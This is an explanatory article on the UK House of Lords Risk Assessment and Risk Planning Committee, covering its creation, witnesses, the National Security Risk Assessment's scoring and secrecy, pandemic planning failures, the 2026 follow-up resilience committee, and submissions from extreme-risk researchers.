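# Evidence and witnesses heard by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee

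## The committee, its call for evidence and how witnesses were chosen

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee was a temporary committee of the upper chamber of the United Kingdom's Parliament. Between November 2020 and June 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it took evidence on how well the country assesses and prepares for extreme risks, including pandemics, power grid failures, severe space weather, cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Officials, scientists, insurers, generals, charity workers and three novelists appeared before it, and anyone could submit written evidence. In its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee called the government's risk management system "deficient and too inflexible".

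The committee was a special inquiry committee, a type that the Lords sets up to study one subject for about a year. According to *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Randalls Monitoring, the Lords Liaison Committee invites members to propose subjects every year, and the House has appointed four such committees each session since a review in 2013. The Institute for Government, a think tank, calls them by their older name, ad hoc committees, and notes that they normally dissolve once they have reported. This one ceased to exist on 3 December 2021, the day its report came out, so it could not press ministers on the government's reply, which arrived the following March.

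The House appointed the committee on 15 October 2020 to study how the country assesses and plans for risks, and limited its remit to "disruptive national hazards". It reappointed the committee on 13 May 2021, when a new parliamentary session began. Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom chaired it. *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (House of Lords, 2020) lists the other eleven members: Lords Browne of Ladyton, Clement-Jones, Mair, O'Shaughnessy, Rees of Ludlow, Robertson of Port Ellen, Triesman and Willetts, Baronesses McGregor-Smith and Symons of Vernham Dean, and Viscount Thurso. Browne was a former defence secretary, Robertson a former secretary general of NATO and Mair a professor of civil engineering.

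### How the committee came about

The proposal came from Lord Rees, a cosmologist and a founder of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies dangers to humanity's survival. The Liaison Committee shortlisted the idea on 17 June 2020, according to its minutes, the House of Lords' *Decisions Document* (2020). The competing proposals were a national plan for sport, from Lord Moynihan, and a joint proposal on net zero carbon emissions from Lord Ravensdale and Lord Browne.

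Rees made the case to the Liaison Committee on 13 July, in an online hearing transcribed in the House of Lords' *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). He argued that multiplying the probability of a rare catastrophe by its consequences, as an insurer does when setting a premium, gives an expected cost "in the billions or tens of billions", and that current spending was "peanuts in comparison". Twenty-one peers, including Mair and Willetts, had already expressed interest.

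In the questions that followed, Earl Howe wanted the proposed inquiry to avoid Covid-19 altogether because so many other bodies were looking into it, and Rees agreed. Baroness Hayter asked whether a government that undermined faith in democracy would count as a risk. Rees thought this was a major issue but beyond the scope of a one-year inquiry. He also warned that some assessments, such as those of terrorism, would need access to classified information.

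The House approved the plan on 29 July. Lord McFall said in the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th July 2020* (2020), that the Liaison Committee had considered 24 proposals and was recommending two for the time being, on sport and risk. Its criteria included whether a proposal made good use of members' expertise, crossed departmental boundaries and could be completed in one session. The net zero proposal was not recommended, and Browne joined the risk committee instead.

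Some organised advocacy preceded the committee's creation. Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told the committee that a 2020 paper by Caroline Baylon and Hilton "was written alongside working for Lord Rees on advocating for this committee". Hilton also ran the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers, and in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* listed the new committee among the group's main achievements, "confirmed April 2020". That date is too early, because the Liaison Committee had not yet shortlisted anything in April. The charity Founders Pledge also wrote, in its donor recommendation *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, that the group had helped Rees succeed. Both accounts come from people with a reason to claim influence, so they are good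 evidence that the group campaigned but weaker evidence that the campaign decided the matter. Hilton's disclosure matters for reading the submission because it shows that the evidence came from someone who had helped to bring the inquiry about.

### The risk assessment and the "100 fatalities"

Most of the evidence concerned a classified document. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's assessment of the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country. At the time, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS), a unit of the Cabinet Office, oversaw a new edition every two years, and the 2019 edition covered about 130 risks. Departments did much of the work. As the House of Lords report describes it, the process ran like this:

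1. Each department looks for risks in its own field and writes a scenario for each one, after consulting experts, other departments, the intelligence community and industry.
2. Groups of independent experts, which the CCS convenes, challenge the scenario.
3. The department scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for its likelihood over the next two years, and from 1 to 5 for its impact on such things as human welfare, the economy and essential services. Each extra point stands for a tenfold increase, so a risk with a likelihood of 4 is a hundred times as probable as one with a 2.
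4. Departmental science advisers review the result, and then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, senior officials and ministers sign it off. One department takes the lead in planning for each risk.

The scenario in step 1 is the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which lies between the most likely form of an event and the worst conceivable one. The government defines it, in a passage Hilton quotes, as "the worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk" after discounting highly unlikely variations. Choosing the scenario is a matter of judgement, and the committee accepted that it was a planning tool, not a forecast. The scores are for the chosen scenario, so if it is too mild, the impact score will be too low, and planners may give the risk too low a priority.

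After completing each NSRA, the government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register (NRR). In the 2017 edition, the government estimated that an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths. Rees quoted that figure to the Liaison Committee ("How wrong we were"), Hilton quoted it in writing, and the committee put it in the second paragraph of its report. When the report came out, Arbuthnot compared the figure with a British death toll of more than 140,000, in remarks published by Wired-Gov.

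Arbuthnot described the figure as advice about "a Coronavirus pandemic", which is a little stronger than what the government had written. The register's category covered emerging infectious diseases in general, and it treated pandemic influenza separately, as a serious threat. Pandemics had been in the top tier of national security risks for a decade. The mistake was to assume that a very large pandemic would be influenza and that any other new disease would stay small. This error was damaging, but it does not by itself show that the other scenarios were too mild. It was also public and easy to understand, which made it harder for the officials who gave evidence to defend the system.

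### The call for evidence

The committee almost certainly launched its call for evidence on 7 December 2020, although its report gives the date as 23 December. Parliament's announcement from the time, the House of Lords' *Call for evidence launched on national risk assessment and risk planning* (2020), is dated Monday 7 December and says that the committee "today invites written contributions". A notice of 24 November, the House of Lords' *How safe is the United Kingdom from risks and emergencies?* (2020), had said to expect the call "imminently". The December announcement gives the deadline as "28 January 2020", which must mean 2021.

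The call contained twelve numbered questions, most of them several questions in one. They fall into five groups.

| Questions | Subject | What the committee asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | The risks | Which extreme risks are most significant, and are they "discrete, linked or systemic"? What does "extreme risk" mean? Where is the UK "poorly prepared", and why? |
| 3, 5, 6 | The assessment | How could it become more "rigorous, wide-ranging and consistent"? Which risks do the NSRA's inclusion criteria exclude? How well does five-point scoring support policy decisions? |
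| 4, 7 | Assurance and accountability | "What level of assurance should the Government be seeking"? How effectively do departments mitigate risks, and "is further oversight or accountability required"? |
| 8, 9 | Local responders and the public | How well do local responders understand national plans? "What is the role of the individual in relation to national crises?" What are the lessons of Covid-19? |
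| 10, 11, 12 | Capability and incentives | What is the role of exercises? What can the UK learn from companies, local bodies and other countries? Which behaviours would strengthen resilience, and how could government encourage them? |

Several of these questions assume a weakness. Someone who thought the NSRA adequate would have had little to say in answer to "how could the Government's approach to risk assessment be strengthened", and much of the criticism in the written evidence was given in response to such questions. The submissions' agreement that the system needed reform is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and their specific reasons deserve more weight than the agreement itself.

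The call for evidence defined a "hazard" as an emergency without malicious intent and a "threat" as one that arises from malicious intent. By those definitions, the committee's remit of "disruptive national hazards" excluded terrorism and cyberattack, but the committee took evidence on both.

### Who wrote and who was invited

The committee counted 99 pieces of written evidence and 85 oral witnesses in 29 sessions. Written evidence came in response to an open call, from universities, learned societies, local emergency planners, Airbus, Netflix, Parents concerned about Hinkley (the site of a nuclear power station), the Aldermaston Women's Peace Camp(aign) and a man worried about plastic waste. The committee invited the oral witnesses, who answered members' questions, numbered 1 to 290 in the transcripts. In its account of the inquiry, the committee explained the order of its subjects but gave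 no criteria for choosing one expert over another.

Only seven people gave both oral and written evidence, according to the witness list. They include Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, and Rachel Swann, the chief constable of Derbyshire. The list is incomplete, since it has 87 distinct reference numbers for written evidence and the stated total is 99. At least one missing item, RSK0061 from De Montfort University, is in Parallel Parliament's catalogue of published submissions.

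The sessions began with central government. Roger Hargreaves, the director of the CCS, appeared alone on 25 November 2020, and two former Government Chief Scientific Advisers followed in the third session. The committee then turned to particular risks and industries:

- artificial intelligence and other technology, flooding, natural hazards, national security and biosecurity
- insurance, the armed forces, nuclear power, oil and gas, and the regulators of energy and telecommunications
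- business and investment, emergency exercises, and practice in Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Sweden

In its last months the committee heard researchers on how to communicate risk, members of Local Resilience Forums (the partnerships of emergency services, councils and other bodies that plan for emergencies in each area), charities, the novelists and the devolved governments. It then heard Penny Mordaunt, the responsible minister, alongside Hargreaves, who was appearing for the second time. Its final witness was Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser.

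The first two sessions took place before the call for evidence went out. Parliament published most of the submissions on 18 and 20 May 2021, after at least 19 of the 29 sessions. The committee could read them earlier, but most oral witnesses had no public copy to respond to. As a result, where a submission contradicts an official's testimony, the two sides usually did not answer each other.

Some of the inquiry was private. The government let members read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA, the less secret of two, which Local Resilience Forums also receive. The committee did not discuss the contents in its report, but said that it had used them "to validate our own conclusions". It also held one private conversation with Mordaunt and one with her successor, Michael Ellis, to advise on changes to the NSRA. Because the NSRA is not public, outsiders can check the committee's criticisms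 of it only against the public evidence.

### Declared interests

Three of the twelve members declared ties to CSER. Rees declared involvement in relevant research there, and Browne and Triesman were visiting researchers. Two oral witnesses came from CSER. The witness list gives Simon Beard's affiliation as CSER and Catherine Rhodes's as a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College, but CSER called Rhodes its executive director in its own account of the inquiry. CSER also sent a written submission, and Hilton, a research affiliate, sent another.

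CSER's presence looks ordinary for a centre in its field. The Future of Humanity Institute, a similar centre at Oxford to which no member declared a tie, also supplied two oral witnesses, Nelson and Piers Millett, and its researchers sent at least two submissions. Other members had similar connections. McGregor-Smith was president of the British Chambers of Commerce, whose director-general testified, and Clement-Jones sat on the advisory board of Airmic, an association of risk managers that submitted evidence.

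The ties probably affected the choice of subject. Rees proposed the inquiry on the premise that governments neglect rare catastrophes, and researchers who share that premise were natural people to ask. It is impossible to tell whether the committee passed over sceptics, because the witness list contains only those who appeared.

David Alexander, professor of risk and disaster reduction at University College London, was both a witness and the committee's specialist adviser. The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2020) transcript records Alexander's testimony in the second session, on 2 December 2020. The committee disclosed both roles, and advisers are often experts in the field. But Alexander's testimony is not independent of the committee's reading of the evidence, so where the two agree they should not count as separate support. Alexander's advice to the committee, unlike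 the testimony, is not public.

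## Testimony from officials, former officials and emergency responders

Roger Hargreaves had been director of the CCS for about six weeks when he became the committee's first witness. He had previously been director of maritime at the Department for Transport and had played no part in the 2019 edition of the NSRA. The transcript, the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), is therefore the account of an official who was responsible for the system but still new to it.

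He defended the NSRA largely by comparing it with what came before. Until 2005, he said, people would meet and "empty their brains of every conceivable horrible situation", and their fears and prejudices drove the planning. Now ministers could use a common method to compare a flood with a terrorist attack. The lead department, the CCS and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser each drew on different experts, which made it harder for one forceful person to decide a score. Ministers became involved afterwards, when they chose where to spend money.

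Lord Browne, a former minister in several departments, said he would have been horrified if a department's assessment had gone to the CCS without his seeing it. Hargreaves was "pretty sure" that Secretaries of State signed off the final returns, but had seen no interference with the results.

He also said twice that other governments regarded the NSRA as a "gold standard", but he did not name any. The committee accepted the general point, writing in its report that the British approach had been "internationally commended" before Covid. The praise is weak evidence of preparedness, because a foreign official could admire the method of comparing risks without knowing whether Britain had bought enough masks.

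In the same session, Lord Rees asked why the NSRA looked only two years ahead, when protective clothing such as masks can be stored for ten or twenty years and the chance of a pandemic might be a little under 5% in any year. Hargreaves answered that a shorter period allows a more specific description, which is more useful to planners, and that departments could stockpile for longer if they chose.

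### Influenza and the disease that came instead

According to Hargreaves, Covid fit neither of two entries in the assessment: pandemic influenza, and outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola or SARS, which planners expected to end quickly. The influenza plan assumed that people would spread the virus while they had symptoms, and that a vaccine would arrive in four to six months. It did not include lockdowns or border closures. Hargreaves said that influenza would not spread without symptoms, but people can pass it on shortly before they feel ill.

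He added that there had been "absolute consensus" on influenza, and that officials had not ignored a vocal minority warning about coronaviruses. Two weeks later, Sir Mark Walport, Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2013 to 2017, gave a different impression in a session with his predecessor, Sir John Beddington (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Walport said that scientists had given plenty of advice about other infections, and that NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, had warned of such viruses. His own guidance for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel that advises ministers in a crisis, included a disease more like smallpox, with a much higher death rate than Covid.

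The two accounts are compatible if scientists warned about new infections in general and nobody insisted on a coronavirus. Even so, Walport's account makes the narrow planning harder to excuse. But he defended the choice of influenza for exercises, saying it was the most probable pandemic and came "roughly every 10 years or so". That overstates the frequency, since historians usually count three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century.

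Lord Robertson asked why the country had run short of protective equipment, since an influenza pandemic would also have required it. It was a good question, because planning for the wrong virus cannot explain that shortage. Walport referred him to the health department.

### Plans without money

Lord Ricketts, who became the first National Security Adviser in 2010, told the committee on 27 January how the government had prepared for a pandemic (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). The government named an influenza pandemic among its highest risks in 2010. The Department of Health wrote contingency plans in 2011 and 2012, and in 2016 the government rehearsed them in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic. Ricketts called this "copybook risk planning", but the government never followed it with serious spending on such things as intensive care beds, ventilators and testing.

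He said that governments fund responses to threats that are already happening. Counterterrorism and cyber defence got money because attacks were under way. A pandemic might come next month or in fifteen years, so the Treasury could always ask whether money for pandemic preparation would do more good in that winter's NHS crisis.

Ricketts was no longer National Security Adviser when most of this happened. He reconstructed it from published documents, and he introduced the Treasury's argument with the words "I can well imagine". So this is an informed guess by someone who knew how such bargaining goes.

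Other witnesses described the same incentive. Walport called the NHS "the national disease service" because its daily work is treating the sick, and said it has little reason to buy expensive insurance against something that may not happen. He had also found it hard to interest anyone in droughts during floods. Beddington thought that looking back at the risk register would show that spending was poorly matched to the level of risk. Hargreaves's agreement carries more weight because he was defending the system. He said that the NSRA helped departments argue for money in spending reviews, but that ministers weighed emergency preparation against everything else in their budgets. He also said that flood defences gave an excellent return, yet the list of worthwhile projects still far exceeded the funds.

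Beddington liked the idea of separate funding tied to the risk register, while Ricketts wanted the government to change its accounting doctrine and shorten the list of risks. In 2010 his team inherited about 80 risks, with another 40 or so in reserve, and cut them to 15 priorities so that ministers would have to choose. The priority list grew to 20 in 2015, and the public register of 2020 had 38 entries. Ricketts thought the register was comprehensive but not much help in deciding what to fund.

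The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) for 9 June records later testimony from three more people with experience of the centre of government: Dame Margaret Beckett, chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy; Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister; and Lord O'Donnell, a former Cabinet Secretary. The committee's conclusions in its report were close to Ricketts's view. It found that prevention was much cheaper than response, but that government had "a traditional disincentive to invest against possible risks".

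Each witness tended to place the failure outside his own former office. Hargreaves, who ran the assessment, pointed to a consensus among experts. Walport, a scientist who had co-signed the foreword to the 2016 risk assessment, said it was "a bit too easy" to blame scientific advice, and pointed to logistics and spending. Ricketts had built the structures of the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that deals with security, and thought they were sound but that the government had not used them. This doesn't make the witnesses wrong, but it does make their admissions the best part of the testimony. They made several, especially about who checked the plans and who was allowed to see them.

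### Who checks the plans

The Secretary of State in the department that leads on a risk is accountable for preparations for it. When Browne asked who made sure these took place, Hargreaves said that there was no formal audit. The CCS monitored the most serious risks closely and others less so, and it could use the Prime Minister's authority to press a department that was falling behind. Its approach to local bodies was also "carrot rather than stick".

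Walport doubted that this was enough. When a risk crosses departments, one of them often has to spend money for another's benefit, and the response was "a bit variable" in the rehearsals he had seen. He asked who had the power to make departments act, and suggested that it should be ministers in the Cabinet Office.

Ricketts disagreed that anything new was needed. His 2010 system had included an annual report to the National Security Council on whether departments had kept their promises. Browne replied that the government's biosecurity strategy had also built in accountability, through committees of the Council, but that the government had stood those committees down to free people to work on Brexit and never restored them. Ricketts said that such tools were "useful only if they are taken out of the shed and used".

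That exchange poses a problem for Ricketts's position. If a busy government can quietly drop a committee, a system that depends on such committees will tend to fail when officials are most stretched. The argument for an outside body or a legal duty is that a busy government would find either harder to drop.

Ricketts wanted one structural change, a clearer line of command in emergencies. He had been ambassador to France, where a préfet takes charge of the emergency services and state resources in each area. In England, he found it unclear whether the mayor, the chief constable or central government was in command during an emergency.

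### Secrecy and missing expertise

Hargreaves said that finding independent challenge was probably his highest priority for the next NSRA. He admitted that when officials convene a committee of experts, they always risk picking people they know or who share their view. He was considering letting experts volunteer information, though he did not want to "open the floodgates" to everyone with an opinion.

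Robertson said the Deputy Master of Trinity House, the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, had told him the day before that nobody had consulted it on the National Risk Register. Hargreaves thought that quite possible, and said the Maritime and Coastguard Agency would have covered the largest accidents at sea.

Beddington said that when he became chief scientific adviser, the register contained nothing about Icelandic volcanoes, although one erupts about every four years. In 2010 an ash cloud from Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace because aviation rules treated any ash in the air as a reason not to fly. He called the physics behind this "nonsensical", because damage to an engine depends on how much ash it meets and for how long. Few people had tested this, because testing it means throwing ash into an engine worth millions of pounds. He also said that scientific advisers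 had only a minor role in the risk assessment when he arrived, and that he had to make "fusses" to change that.

Ricketts also thought the process "quite a closed one", and he included himself in the criticism because his 2010 review had consulted few outsiders. He later sat on a French commission that discussed the thinking behind France's 2013 defence review while officials were still writing it. Its 40 to 45 members included parliamentarians, military officers and a German representative. They agreed not to leak, and mostly kept to that agreement.

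The advisers were milder about what the public should know, although a Research Professional News report, *Next iteration of National Security Risk Assessment could be more open*, counted both among those calling for less secrecy. Walport said there had been "far too little transparency at the beginning" of the pandemic, but he was talking about SAGE, and he thought it had improved. Beddington agreed that people had a moral right to know the risks they faced, but he did not criticise the 2017 public register, which he had read for the first time the day before. He also thought consultation was now working well, but he based this on Hargreaves's evidence and what Walport had just told the committee, so his view does not independently confirm theirs.

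Beddington's best argument for openness was his experience after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. SAGE advised that British citizens did not need to leave Tokyo, even in a reasonable worst case. The French government decided to evacuate its personnel on the day he gave that advice to the Cabinet. At the ambassador's suggestion, Beddington then ran four telephone sessions in which specialists answered callers' questions, and the embassy published the answers in Japanese. He said this countered alarmist press reports.

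It is unclear from the testimony how much of the NSRA the public can see. Hargreaves said that the "overwhelming majority" of its 130 or so risks also appeared in the public register, but Ricketts counted 38 in the new edition. The register may group several risks under one heading, though a reader cannot confirm this without access to the classified document.

Local Resilience Forums were supposed to have better access to information because they receive a version of the NSRA, and Hargreaves said that the CCS also gave them guidance and training. After hearing from forum members, the committee concluded that local responders, volunteers and businesses "all struggle to access the information they need". These statements can both be true, because a forum may have the assessment but lack the departments' plans or permission to share what it knows.

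Local information also failed to reach central government. Dame Angela Eagle, an MP from the Wirral in north-west England, told a later committee that central government had estimated that 8,000 or 9,000 people there would need to shield from Covid. She said the true number was three or four times as high. Local groups found the others and cooked for them with food from supermarkets.

### What exercises found

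Walport gave the most detailed account of Exercise Cygnus. The government planned it for October 2014 but postponed most of it because of Ebola. Walport chaired a mock meeting of SAGE that year, and the main exercise took place in 2016. It mostly tested how the NHS and local responders would cope with very large numbers of sick and dead, and the scientists' main contribution was a model of the epidemic. Its lessons were largely about logistics, which Walport thought Britain handled badly in 2020.

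Other exercises included one on space weather in July 2015 and one on a volcanic eruption in July 2017. Space weather means bursts of radiation and charged matter from the sun. Beddington said it needs rehearsal because, although the most dangerous kind takes one to four days to reach the earth, whether it will disrupt power grids depends on its magnetic direction, which nobody can measure until it passes a satellite about 30 minutes away. A large burst narrowly missed the earth in July 2012. The Met Office now runs a round-the-clock warning service, but Walport, who had chaired the space weather exercise, was still worried about how airlines would handle an event in flight.

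Exercises had found weaknesses, but finding them had not been enough. Walport concluded that government should rehearse a wider range of scenarios. That would help it deal with surprises, but it would not have supplied the missing protective equipment.

### The committee's proposals and the government's answer

The committee took up all three complaints. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience within government, a joint select committee of both Houses of Parliament to scrutinise the work, regular exercises, and an annual audit of risk plans, which Hargreaves had said did not exist. It called the level of secrecy "unacceptable and unnecessary". The committee agreed more with Walport than with Ricketts on whether the old structures would be enough if people used them. But it accepted part of Ricketts's view, and its first recommendation was to bring back the National Security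 Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, or an equivalent.

The UK Government accepted the recommendation to restore the subcommittee in March 2022 and said it had already acted on it. It also cited a strategy, led by a centre of expertise in the Treasury, to improve risk management across departments. Restoring the subcommittee was the easiest request to grant, because it created no outside check on ministers and a later government could abolish it again.

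Peers debated the report on 12 January 2023, thirteen months after it came out. Lord Arbuthnot opened by saying "we thought we were well prepared" (House of Lords, 2023). He recalled Hargreaves's phrase "gold standard" and contrasted it with 211,000 deaths. Lord Clement-Jones said he had joined the committee hoping to study extreme risks from new technology, and had found a government that rarely thought more than two years ahead (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

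### The National Resilience Committee of 2026

The Lords returned to the subject with a committee on national resilience. The House appointed it on 27 January 2026 under Baroness Coussins, with a deadline of 30 November, according to a submission by the Hazards Forum (2026), an engineers' safety body. Hargreaves again gave evidence as director of the CCS on 16 July, alongside Eagle, who had been security minister for a month.

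In the House of Lords' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Coussins told Eagle and Hargreaves that many witnesses thought the system focused more on response than on preparation. Walport had made almost the same complaint in 2020. Eagle and Hargreaves defended the lead-department model. They argued that the specialists in each department know their own field best, and that a separate agency would have to prepare for everything without that knowledge. Hargreaves thought new local bodies would have a similar problem, because councils and emergency services would pass their duties on to these bodies.

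After Covid, the Cabinet Office took on shared responsibility for the most catastrophic risks. Officials also now had a map of critical infrastructure that showed who owned it and what it depended on. Hargreaves said that their understanding of supply chains was "night and day" compared with five years earlier. He was again judging his own work, but he gave an example. When conflict in the Middle East threatened supplies, he said, officials could describe the effects on the first day, which they had not managed when Russia invaded Ukraine.

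He was more critical of the early-pandemic government, calling its centre "quite self-absorbed". He had taken over the CCS in October 2020, before the winter in which the British death toll passed 100,000, though he described Covid as slightly before his time.

His view of the public had changed the most. In 2020 he called it an open question whether to involve people in planning, and recalled that a booklet the government sent to every household about 15 years earlier had little effect. By 2026 official guidance stated that people follow advice better when the government gives them more information, and he was finishing a national campaign on how to prepare.

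The new committee's report, the House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026), came out on 16 November. It called the government complacent and the country underprepared, and it made many of the same complaints as its predecessor. It said that plans dealt with one emergency at a time, that businesses sat "on the fringes", and that ministers should "stop being squeamish" about telling the public of threats. The government does not dispute that risks are linked, and its July progress report (UK Government, 2026) described them as more "interconnected" than ever. The July testimony and the committee's recommendations, also listed in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), differ mostly over who should be in charge and how much the law should require.

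| Subject | Eagle and Hargreaves, July 2026 | The committee, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Keep lead departments, with a security minister who also covers resilience | A Cabinet minister for resilience alone, and a Chief Resilience Officer |
| Exercises | A large pandemic exercise in 2025, and one on an attack on the UK planned for 2027 | A legal duty on companies and public bodies to run stress tests |
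| Local Resilience Forums | No separate legal bodies; a £2.5 million trial shared by five forums; a review of the law due in 2027 | Statutory status and sustainable funding |
| The public | A campaign and a website, with no leaflet to every home | A booklet to every household and an emergency app in several languages |

The committee also asked the Prime Minister to make an annual statement to Parliament on resilience. The exercises row shows the clearest change since 2021, because the government has now rehearsed a pandemic again. But Cygnus was also a large pandemic exercise, and the value of its successor will depend on whether departments fund action on its findings.

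## Written submissions from researchers of extreme risk

The former officials mostly complained that governments had not paid for their own plans. In three written submissions, researchers at Cambridge and Oxford criticised the risk assessment behind those plans, arguing that it omitted or understated the largest risks. One submission came from CSER itself, one from a CSER research affiliate, and one from an Oxford philosopher.

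### How a disaster becomes global

In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, the CSER researchers Avin, Sundaram and colleagues used "extreme risk" to cover global catastrophic risks and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk could cause great loss of life or value across the world. It has no agreed threshold, but researchers have used the death of 10% of humanity or, at the lower end, more than 10 million deaths. An existential risk could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. Humanity could not recover from either, so any response has to come beforehand.

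They gave the Black Death as an example of a global catastrophe and wrote that nothing so extreme had happened in living memory. The World Health Organization later estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths from the Covid pandemic in 2020 and 2021, which is above the lower threshold.

They recommended breaking every such risk into three parts:

1. A critical system, meaning something people need in order to survive, goes past its safe limits.
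2. Some mechanism spreads the damage around the world.
3. People fail to prevent or contain the first two.

In their pandemic example, the critical system is the human body. A disease attacks a vital part of it and kills a large share of the people infected. Transport networks and human contact then carry the disease everywhere, and it becomes a catastrophe if nobody identifies and contains it in time. For climate change, the critical system is agriculture, the weather spreads the damage, and conflicting interests stop countries from ending it.

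Splitting the risk up like this gives a government several places to act. British planners had concentrated on one virus, which belongs to the first part. Surveillance, testing and border measures deal with the second and third parts, and they would have been useful against influenza or a coronavirus. But the scheme gives no probabilities and no costs, so it can't tell a minister which part to spend money on. (It comes from a 2018 paper whose co-authors included Lord Rees, so one member of the committee already knew it well.)

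Avin and colleagues also argued that tackling hazards one at a time does little if society stays vulnerable in ways common to many of them. An earthquake, for example, is dangerous largely because of how people have built things. They recommended strengthening systems that matter in many crises, such as electricity, food and information sharing. One example was "epistemic security", a society's ability to agree on the facts and act on them in a crisis. They thought polarisation and new technology were weakening it.

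Their other theme was global justice. They argued that injustice worsens climate change and conflict and hinders cooperation against them, and that those who pay for prevention often did not cause the danger. They also wanted governments to consider future generations, who cannot speak for themselves. This part of their evidence is less developed than the rest. They raised reasonable questions about who should bear the cost, but did not explain how an official scoring risks for the NSRA should answer them.

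### Hilton on the scoring of risks

Hilton dealt with the NSRA's method in detail, which makes his submission the most useful of the three for anyone who wanted to change that method. He and Caroline Baylon had interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, mostly before Covid, so the officials' worries were mostly not hindsight. They had also interviewed risk experts from universities and industry. But twelve officials is a small sample, the submission does not explain how Hilton and Baylon chose them, and some of his best evidence comes from published documents rather than the interviews.

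Hilton first criticised the two-year horizon. Until 2019 the assessment had looked five years ahead, with some longer-term thinking. The change should have little effect on the ranking of risks that are about equally likely every year, such as solar storms, because it reduces the likelihood of all of them by a similar proportion. It matters much more for risks that are growing. Hilton gave the example of disinformation, which entered the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone infrastructure.

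He thought that assessors also relied too much on recent events. They added volcanic ash only in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although there was already good evidence of a major eruption in the 1780s. For pandemics, they looked at the influenza of 1918, SARS and Ebola, but not at cholera or plague.

The NSRA also left out anything less likely than about 1 in 100,000 a year. An event with that probability that would kill 10 million people causes an average of 100 deaths a year. Hilton pointed out that the safety regulator asks nuclear power stations to keep each member of the public's risk of death below the same 1 in 100,000 a year. His example of such an unlikely event was an eruption large enough to stop food production worldwide. Researchers have suggested preparing for that cheaply by storing mushroom spores and bacteria that can be grown on wood for food.

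His stronger objection was that applying a threshold requires estimating a likelihood. For a new technology the estimate may be little better than a guess, and if it wrongly falls below the threshold, the risk is left out of the document altogether. A cut-off based on probability alone is a poor way to shorten the list. A threshold still has some use, because officials cannot plan for everything, and Lord Ricketts thought the list was already too long.

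Hilton also argued that the "reasonable worst-case scenario" partly reflected what government could cope with. He cited the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that the real worst case was bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those infected. Planners found this "almost unpreparable for", so they used the 1918 influenza, which was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for".

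That may be a sensible way to choose a planning exercise, but it is a mistake to chart the resulting scenario beside others as if it measured how bad the risk could be. Hilton wrote "if this is correct" because he was inferring a general practice from a few sources. He also compared the 2020 register's scenario for a financial crisis with the figures the Treasury used when it reformed banking: a 4.5% likelihood and a cost of 63% of GDP. The register's scenario appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging.

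The table below illustrates his point about the five-point impact scale. The first five rows are the bands he reported, and the last three continue the same pattern.

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Up to £10 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | £10 million–£100 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | £100 million–£1 billion |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | £1 billion–£10 billion |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over £10 billion |
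| 6, if it existed | 5,001–25,000 | £100 billion–£1 trillion |
| 7, if it existed | 25,001–125,000 | £1 trillion–£10 trillion |
| 8, if it existed | 125,001–625,000 | £10 trillion–£100 trillion |

Each level represents about five times as many deaths as the one before. Covid had killed more than 100,000 people in Britain by February 2021, when Hilton placed it at 7 or 8. The 211,000 deaths that Lord Arbuthnot cited two years later would score 8. Hilton placed the 2008 financial crisis, which cost more than £1 trillion, at 7. On the existing scale, all of these score 5, the same as an accident that kills just over 1,000 people.

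The bands rise tenfold with each extra point of impact for money but not for deaths, so the House of Lords report makes a small mistake in describing every extra point as a tenfold increase. Hilton warned that officials need to take care when combining scores of this kind, and Sir John Beddington told the committee that the overall score was an average, which he did not find meaningful. If a risk scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for each of the other six types of impact the committee listed, its average would be about 1.6, so a disaster that killed a very large number of people could look minor.

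Despite these criticisms, Hilton thought the UK did reasonably well compared with other countries and had a more comprehensive process than most. He cited the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked Britain among the countries best prepared for a pandemic but found significant weaknesses everywhere. He also praised the Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan, which planners can adjust as the sea rises, and contrasted it with the pandemic influenza strategy, which had few options.

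### Ord's three lines of defence

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed new institutions in *Three lines of defence*. The title comes from a common arrangement in large companies, in which one group manages risks day to day, a second oversees the first, and a third audits the work. Hilton also recommended this arrangement.

Ord's first line would consist of eight small units inside departments, covering artificial intelligence, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, risk management across government, and international work. The AI unit would have three officials and cost about £260,000 a year. It would follow progress in AI and bring technical experts into government.

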